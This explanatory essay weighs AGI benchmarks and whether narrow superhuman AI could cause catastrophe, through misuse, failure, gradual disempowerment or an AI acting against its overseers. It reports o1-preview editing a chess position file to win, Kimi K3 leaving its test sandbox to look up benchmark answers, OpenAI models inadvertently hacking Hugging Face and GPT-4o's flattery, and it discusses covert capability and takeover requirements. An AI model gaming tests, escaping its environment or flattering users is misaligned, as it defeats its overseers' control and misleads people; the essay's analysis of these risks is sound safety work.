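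Test designers can choose tasks less arbitrarily by taking them from paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, covers 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. They rated GPT-5's work at least as good 39% of the time. The Remote Labor Index, published that October by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses complete freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs. GPT-5 produced acceptable work on under 2% of them. GDPval's tasks were shorter and came with clearer instructions, so test designers still have a lot of choice even when they limit themselves to paid work.

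Newer models have done much better on GDPval. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on 71% of tasks in December 2025. But OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and a perfect score on unfamiliar games can't show whether a model meets that definition.

### Timing how fast a system learns

Goldfeder and colleagues think any checklist of skills is hopeless, because the skills someone could test are endless. They propose measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks. Their goal, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can learn to beat people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. Their proposal resembles Chollet's definition, but they reject his view that researchers should compare AI with people. A program that improves by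 playing against itself can pass human level without imitating a person, so they see no reason to organise a test around human level.

Their own definition still uses people as a standard, since the system has to exceed humans at every human task. Measuring learning time also requires choosing a target level of skill, such as how good someone must be at chess before we say she has learned it. A human level is often the obvious choice.

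Comparisons of learning speed, like those of efficiency, depend on the units. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess engine after four hours, but in that time it played nearly 20 million games against itself. The surgeon, at three games a day for eight years, has played about 9,000. AlphaZero became far stronger in much less time, but it used over 2,000 times as many games. Elapsed time matters more for tasks that a computer can simulate, but the number of trials matters more in medicine or management, where every trial takes time and mistakes hurt people.

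The hardest part is deciding which tasks count. Goldfeder and colleagues include non-human tasks only if they have "utility", to exclude endless pointless ones. They don't define the word, but mention economic value and social agreement as possible definitions. Although they say the choice makes little difference to their argument, it could change which system a benchmark ranks higher. Suppose one system learns tax law in a day and protein folding in a month, and another does the reverse. The first is the faster learner if we measure utility by what clients will pay this year, but the second may be if we measure it by benefits to medicine.

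Usefulness may be the wrong criterion for forecasting danger. Few people would call designing a lethal virus useful, but a government would want to know how quickly an AI could learn to do it.

### A good test for people can be a bad test for AI

A benchmark has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it claims to measure. Intelligence tests have some validity for people because psychologists have found that high scorers also tend to do well at school and at work. Those findings all come from studies of people, so they don't automatically apply to AI.

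A program can do well on a test without having all the abilities that people use to do well on it. Chess is the classic example. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed what the game demands of human players, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a champion program would need those abilities too. In 1997 Deep Blue used a vast search to become the first program to beat a reigning world champion in a match, and Chollet says its designers learned little about human thought. The bar exam is another example. We can safely assume that a person who passes it will remember tomorrow what a client said today. GPT-4 passed it in 2023, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero for storing memories.

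Training data can also make benchmark scores misleading. Ryan Kearns notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that models can memorise answers from training, and that small changes to a question, such as a new name in an arithmetic problem, can sharply alter scores. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to detect memorisation.

Kearns is mainly concerned with a subtler problem. Larger models do better on almost everything, so when researchers look for a common ability behind the scores, they may simply rediscover size. Kearns's alternative has three layers:

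1. A model's size influences its abilities.
2. Its abilities influence its scores.
3. Each score also contains some error.

When applied to public leaderboard results, this approach removed the dominant factor that seemed to reflect model size. It also more accurately predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis than a method that ignores measurement error.

Kearns hopes that combining many flawed benchmarks will give a good estimate of an ability, because their errors should average out. That works if the errors are independent. If every mathematics benchmark uses problems with short, easily checked answers, we would still learn little from a hundred of them about whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem.

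Benchmarks predict each other quite well, and in Zhu's data this was true even of tests that imitate paid work. These correlations help a buyer choose between models, but they don't show that the best one could do the job. They can't reveal a weakness that every model shares, such as losing track of instructions after two weeks. Finding such weaknesses requires comparing benchmark scores with results from months of real work. Chollet put this kind of check first among his requirements for a good benchmark, though he acknowledged in 2019 that he had not yet done it for ARC.

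### Do human-based tests miss what AI does best?

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a test limited to human tasks will miss some of what AI can do. For example, AI can estimate a person's smoking habits from an image of their retina, but nobody would include that task in a test for people because everyone would fail. Chollet gives a less obvious example. People are very good at finding a short route through a few dozen points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest point it hasn't visited. Although the two problems look almost the same, finding a short route is the only one that resembles anything our ancestors needed to do.

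Chollet uses examples like this to argue *for* a human standard. Since no mind is good at everything, any test must choose a range of tasks, and human tasks are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully. People also need a reference they understand. A politician can understand "as good as a typical accountant" but not a score on an abstract scale of adaptation speed.

These arguments are compatible if we choose a benchmark's tasks separately from the standard we compare the results to. Chess ratings began as a way to compare people, but they now extend above the world champion's rating because programs can play each other. A benchmark could likewise include tasks that no person can do, and report human results wherever they exist. For some tasks, such as finding a way to break a widely used cipher, we can interpret an AI's success without knowing how an educated adult would have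 done.

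## Could AI that is superhuman in only a few fields cause a catastrophe?

An AI that could break widely used ciphers and do nothing else would score close to zero on a broad test of intelligence, but someone could still use it to expose bank payments and military orders. Whether a system like this could cause a catastrophe depends on how much of the work it would have to do by itself, which differs between the four routes in the table.

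| Route | What the AI does | What it gets from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Provides one or more dangerous skills | People supply the motive, the plan and the other skills |
| Failure of a vital system | Makes a mistake in its normal job | People have put it in charge of something important |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Does work that people used to do | People and companies decide to hand the work over |
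| Acting against its overseers | Pursues an aim they would stop if they could | Perhaps only access to computers |

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a global catastrophe would today require more than 800 million deaths within five years, and few disasters would meet it. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, just under 3% of those alive at the time. Many of the harms people expect from narrow AI would be far smaller than that.

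### Why chess engines are harmless

Stockfish has been far better than any human at chess for years, yet few people fear it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, points out that people can't predict a top chess program's moves, but they can safely predict that it will only play chess. He treats this as the mark of narrow AI: people can predict what kind of thing it will do, even though its results may surprise them.

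A language model playing chess can do more than choose moves. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, told several models to beat the chess engine Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview was a much weaker player than Stockfish, but it sometimes edited the file that recorded the position to give itself a winning one. It could do this because it knew about files as well as chess and could run commands, whereas Stockfish can only output a move.

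Aguirre thinks the distinctive danger of AI lies where three properties meet:

- **Autonomy** is the ability to act independently.
- **Generality** is breadth of scope together with adaptability.
- **Intelligence** is competence at mental tasks.

People combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he wants governments to forbid AI that combines all three at or above the level of top human experts. He would allow what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of them or has it only to a limited degree. His mildest examples each have only one: a bot that bids in auctions (autonomy), a small language model (generality) and the Go program AlphaGo (intelligence). Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and would need careful management.

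This scheme is attractive because people keep some way of stopping the system. They can outwit a weak one, leave a passive one switched off, and act outside the field of a narrow one. Aguirre also thinks people would lose surprisingly little without the full combination. Medical researchers, for instance, need powerful tools more than they need an artificial medical researcher.

He makes an important exception in a footnote, though, where he says an AI with expert skill in virology should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. He therefore concedes that one of the three properties can be dangerous without the other two, if the subject is dangerous enough. Chess engines are harmless partly because they are narrow and passive, but also because being good at chess doesn't hurt anyone.

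Aguirre's proposed limit on computing power would not catch such a system either, because a dangerous specialized system could be small. He suggests a cap of 10^27 operations for training and running a model, which would restrain large general models. By his figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train and AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of that, which puts AlphaFold some five million times below the cap.

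### One skill in the wrong hands

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first society-wide AI disasters will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. Its main example is an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon and needs only a model with powerful biological abilities. It also mentions large cyberattacks and beginners who get help building a radioactive "dirty bomb". In cases of misuse, a person decides to do harm and the AI provides the means.

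An expert needs much less help from AI than a beginner does. Suppose a harmful project requires five skills, and failing at any one of them makes the whole project fail. An expert has a 90% chance of managing each of four skills but only a 10% chance of managing the fifth. A beginner has a 10% chance with each of the five. AI raises the chance to 90% for any skill it covers.

| Chance of success | No AI | AI covers the expert's missing skill | AI covers all five skills |
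|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7% | 59% | 59% |
| Beginner | 0.001% | 0.009% | 59% |

The narrow AI makes both people nine times as likely to succeed, but only the expert becomes a serious threat. The broad AI helps the expert no more than the narrow one does. So narrow AI mainly increases the danger from people who are already nearly capable of great harm, while broad AI also increases the number of those people. That increase could be the much larger effect, because there are far more beginners than experts.

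Transformer gives no evidence for its biological example, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In 2025 scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models trained on DNA had designed working viruses that infect bacteria. These models are clearly narrow, since they can't hold a conversation. But people chose the goal and did all the laboratory work, and they had kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data. The result shows that a specialised model can do difficult biological design, but not how much such a model would help someone who wanted to cause an epidemic.

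Lack of practical skill has been a serious obstacle to biological attacks in the past. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. A model that helped only with design would have solved only part of the cult's problem, while a general model might help with more of it. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons. This does not show that the models would have given such help.

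Biology matters more than the other examples because a disease can spread without further help, whereas an attacker who steals passwords from one company has to do more work to rob the next. If misuse of narrow AI could kill hundreds of millions of people, it would most likely involve something that multiplies by itself.

Hacking requires less from the human partner, because an AI can do most of the work on a computer. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The letter listed hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities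 at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Astra, however, is a general model. Earlier programs that could only hack were much less impressive. In 2016 Mayhem, a program built to find and repair software flaws, won a machine-only contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It then came last in a contest against human teams. A specialised program with today's computing power might do far better, but the AI that now worries companies can also do unrelated tasks, such as writing essays and planning holidays.

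### When the discovery is the danger

Mathematics can be dangerous too, because it can be used to break cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that was designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

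On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that they had found with unreleased models. These weaknesses are more serious because they affect cryptography that already protects the internet. According to the joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They also now plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography, which does not share the weaknesses, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

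This is good evidence that a narrow *skill* can threaten systems almost everyone uses. An AI doesn't have to understand people, make long plans or control a robot to find a flaw in a cipher. Once someone has written the flaw down, they can exploit it without the AI. Switching off the model would stop a rogue agent, but it wouldn't stop people from using a discovery that had already leaked.

It is weaker evidence about narrow *systems*, because the unreleased models may well be general. It also doesn't show that the AI was dangerous by itself, because people ran the tests, recognised what they had found and reported it. A criminal would still have to turn the mathematics into a working attack and get hold of the messages.

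OpenAI and Anthropic say in their statement that the cryptographic weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes this as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent. But the companies' haste suggests that the threat is real. They note that other laboratories are also making progress, so secrecy may help only for a limited time.

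### Can developers remove a dangerous skill?

If dangerous skills were separate from general ability, a developer could remove them and sell the rest. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone could download and run it. A company can't recall weights once it has published them, and it has little control over what people do with them.

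Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at attacking software during training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to some security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open model (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

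The company then compared the resulting model with a version trained without the cuts. Its test used recently discovered flaws in real software, and a model passed a task if it exploited the flaw within three attempts. The scores come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The last column divides each model's successes by its failures.

| Model | Tasks solved | Successes per failure |
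|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 |

With the security material included, K3.1 Pro scored 57.2 points more than K3. Removing that material reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Maier concludes that the removal had a measurable but limited effect.

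The effect looks larger in the last column, where the cuts more than halved the ratio of successes to failures. A harder test might have found a wider gap, because a model that already solves nine tasks in ten has little room to score higher. But the released model's ratio is still more than eight times K3's. By Moonshot's count, the cuts also took its model from above DeepSeek's to below it, roughly as the company wanted.

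The most likely explanation is that attacking software is mostly programming. A good programmer looks for the places where a program will go wrong, whether she intends to repair them or exploit them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training in one of mathematics, programming and science improved performance in the others, so we would expect training in programming to improve hacking to some extent. Moonshot probably could not have removed more of the hacking skill without making the model worse at programming. On a test of general programming, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

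However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so the new model kept whatever K3 had learned about security. A model that had never seen any of this material might have scored lower. The experiment tests how well a developer can remove a skill late in training, which is harder than never teaching it.

Some biological knowledge seems easier to leave out. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch on text with material about dangerous biology filtered out. The models knew much less about that subject, did about as well on unrelated tests, and were hard to teach the subject afterwards. This may be because such knowledge consists largely of particular facts, which a model can't work out from general reading, whereas hacking uses general reasoning about code. The models could still use the missing information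 if someone supplied it, though, and a much more capable model might work out more for itself.

So no single answer covers every dangerous skill, which makes it harder to write rules. In October 2026 China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software, and to restrict AI tools that find software flaws. Such a rule is easy to apply to a program like Mayhem but much harder to apply to a general model that can find flaws because it is good at programming.

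### When people give a narrow system too much control

A system can cause a disaster by failing, even if it isn't skilled at anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, which grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations. No AI was at fault. The update did so much damage because many organisations relied on the same product.

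Narrow AI could cause a catastrophe if many institutions relied on the same system. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have their own AI for calculating drug doses, and each AI fails on one day in 1,000. On average, one hospital's AI fails each day, and neighbouring hospitals can take its patients. If they all switch to a single AI that fails equally often, they will usually go years without a failure, and then every hospital will be affected on the same day. The average number of hospitals affected per day is the same, but only the shared AI could overwhelm a whole country.

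In one respect, an AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it is superhuman. If an AI calculates doses better than any pharmacist, hospitals have good reason to all adopt it and stop paying pharmacists to check its work, whereas they would keep more people involved if the AI were worse.

The closest case to a global catastrophe involved a very simple machine. In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors. If the alarm had triggered a counter-attack automatically, a system that could only detect missiles might have started a nuclear war.

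The Soviet system is a problem for the idea that narrow AI is safe because people know what kind of thing it will do. The system did the kind of thing it was built to do, but how much harm a predictable output can cause depends on what people have connected it to.

Aguirre doesn't think narrowness is enough by itself to make AI safe. His partial answer is to require developers of autonomous systems to state the probability of a failure and justify the figure, as engineers do in other fields where lives are at stake. The probability would have to be very low, because a system with a one in 1,000 chance of starting a war each year has nearly a 10% chance of starting one within a century. Narrowness still helps, because an engineer can list the ways an alarm can fail, which is much harder for a system that can do almost anything.

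### A thousand specialists

People could also lose control of their future without any attack or accident, and without any AI system seeking power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, governments and companies will have less reason to serve people.

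Aguirre describes a similar danger, in which AI systems run by a few giant companies absorb much of social and economic life. He thinks many of the risks of superhuman AI would remain even if it reliably did what its owners wanted.

This route requires AI to be capable in many fields, but those capabilities could be spread over many systems. One AI might approve loans, another write news reports and another choose which patients to treat first, with none of them able to do the others' work. Transformer notes that AI's skill with language has already upended the job market for translators. It also suggests that the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which may have played a part in several suicides, was a form of emotional manipulation. Both are harms, but they fall far short of the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, because translators who lose their jobs can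 still vote and most people's work is still needed.

Separate specialist AIs would probably slow the process, because someone would have to build a new system for every job, and people could move into work that no system could do yet. A single AI that learned new jobs as easily as a person does would leave people fewer jobs to move into.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought specialized systems could meet most of the demand for advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he pictured a growing collection of AI services, each doing a limited task. To plan a bridge, one service might propose designs, another test them and a third estimate the costs, and then people would choose a design. Some services would help to develop new ones, so the whole collection could become extremely general, but no single system would need goals beyond its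 own task.

Aguirre likes this approach because people could inspect what passes from one component to the next. It is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of an AI acting against its overseers, but it does much less about the other routes to catastrophe. A criminal could hire ten services as easily as an architect could, and a government that could buy every service it needed would need its citizens as little as one that owned a single superhuman machine.

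The industry has developed only partly as Drexler expected. Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of fields together, and the other leading companies also sell general models, so separate specialists are not the main product. But people do use these models somewhat like services, by giving them one limited job at a time. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition would push developers away from such arrangements, because a tool that waits for a person's approval is slower than an agent that acts by itself. Companies now run agents for hours without help, which suggests that he was right about the competitive pressure.

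### What an AI would need to defeat its overseers

Transformer accepts that one danger, the loss of human control over AI, does depend on AGI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a shorter list of requirements in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he first circulated in 2021. He is concerned with systems that have three properties:

- **Advanced capability** means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
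- **Planning** means making and carrying out plans towards goals, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness** means that this model includes, reasonably accurately, what the system could achieve by gaining power over people and what would happen if it lost it.

Because of the word "some", an AI could meet all three conditions and still be very bad at cooking, comedy and calming a frightened patient. The table applies the conditions to four kinds of system.

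| System | Powerful skill | Planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | No | Only within a game | No |
| A program that only breaks ciphers | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| A small language model | No | A little | A little |
| A leading AI agent in 2026 | Yes, in some fields | Yes, but unreliable on long projects | Some |

Stockfish lacks two of the three properties, so no improvement in its chess would make it a threat. It could become far better at the game without containing any information about the people who can switch it off.

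Carlsmith's conditions require less breadth than AGI but probably a lot of adaptability. People who discovered that an AI was working against them would change their passwords, disconnect computers and look for the AI's weaknesses. Pelrine beat a Go program stronger than any professional because it had one weakness and could not adjust once he had found it. An AI that was brilliant only at hacking might lose to people in the same way. But Pelrine could play as many games as he liked, and people might not get a second chance against an AI that had done enough damage in the first few hours.

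The properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre admits that pushing one of his three very far tends to raise the others, and that a highly general and capable AI might be easy to make autonomous. Carlsmith similarly argues that developers have reasons to build in planning and strategic awareness, because they are useful for many jobs, and that both may also appear as by-products of training a system to do something complicated. Running a company, for example, requires a good understanding of who has power over whom.

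Recent incidents show that models can cross boundaries without anything like a plan to take over. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 got out of its closed test environment in August and looked up the answers to a benchmark online. A chess engine could not have done either, because both took skill at hacking, some freedom to act, and enough general knowledge to see that the answer to a problem might lie outside the model's environment. But a model could do these things without being good at everything or having any interest in power.

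In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and did not test the models themselves.

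METR's judgement supports the view that an AI needs more than a few superhuman skills to overpower its overseers. Anthropic's models were already finding new attacks on ciphers in July, yet Jurkovic and colleagues thought they still lacked the abilities needed to pose a catastrophic threat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. A model could be excellent at mathematics and still be bad at hiding its actions for three weeks.

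An earlier test of Claude Mythos 5, which METR (2026) ran in June, gives some idea of what was missing. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered. METR thought the model probably couldn't automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. An AI that can't choose sensible priorities is unlikely to carry out a long secret campaign, even if it is brilliant at mathematics.

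Developers are trying to fix those weaknesses because they also make a model less useful. Gaining a few more specific abilities, such as keeping track of a long project and noticing when a plan has gone wrong, might therefore remove much of the protection without making the model as broad as a person. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still judged the catastrophic risk from automating AI research to be low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such automation by mid-July.

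Knowing which abilities to watch would help, but researchers have no agreed way to test for them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether a model behaves well in general or has only learned to pass the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents.
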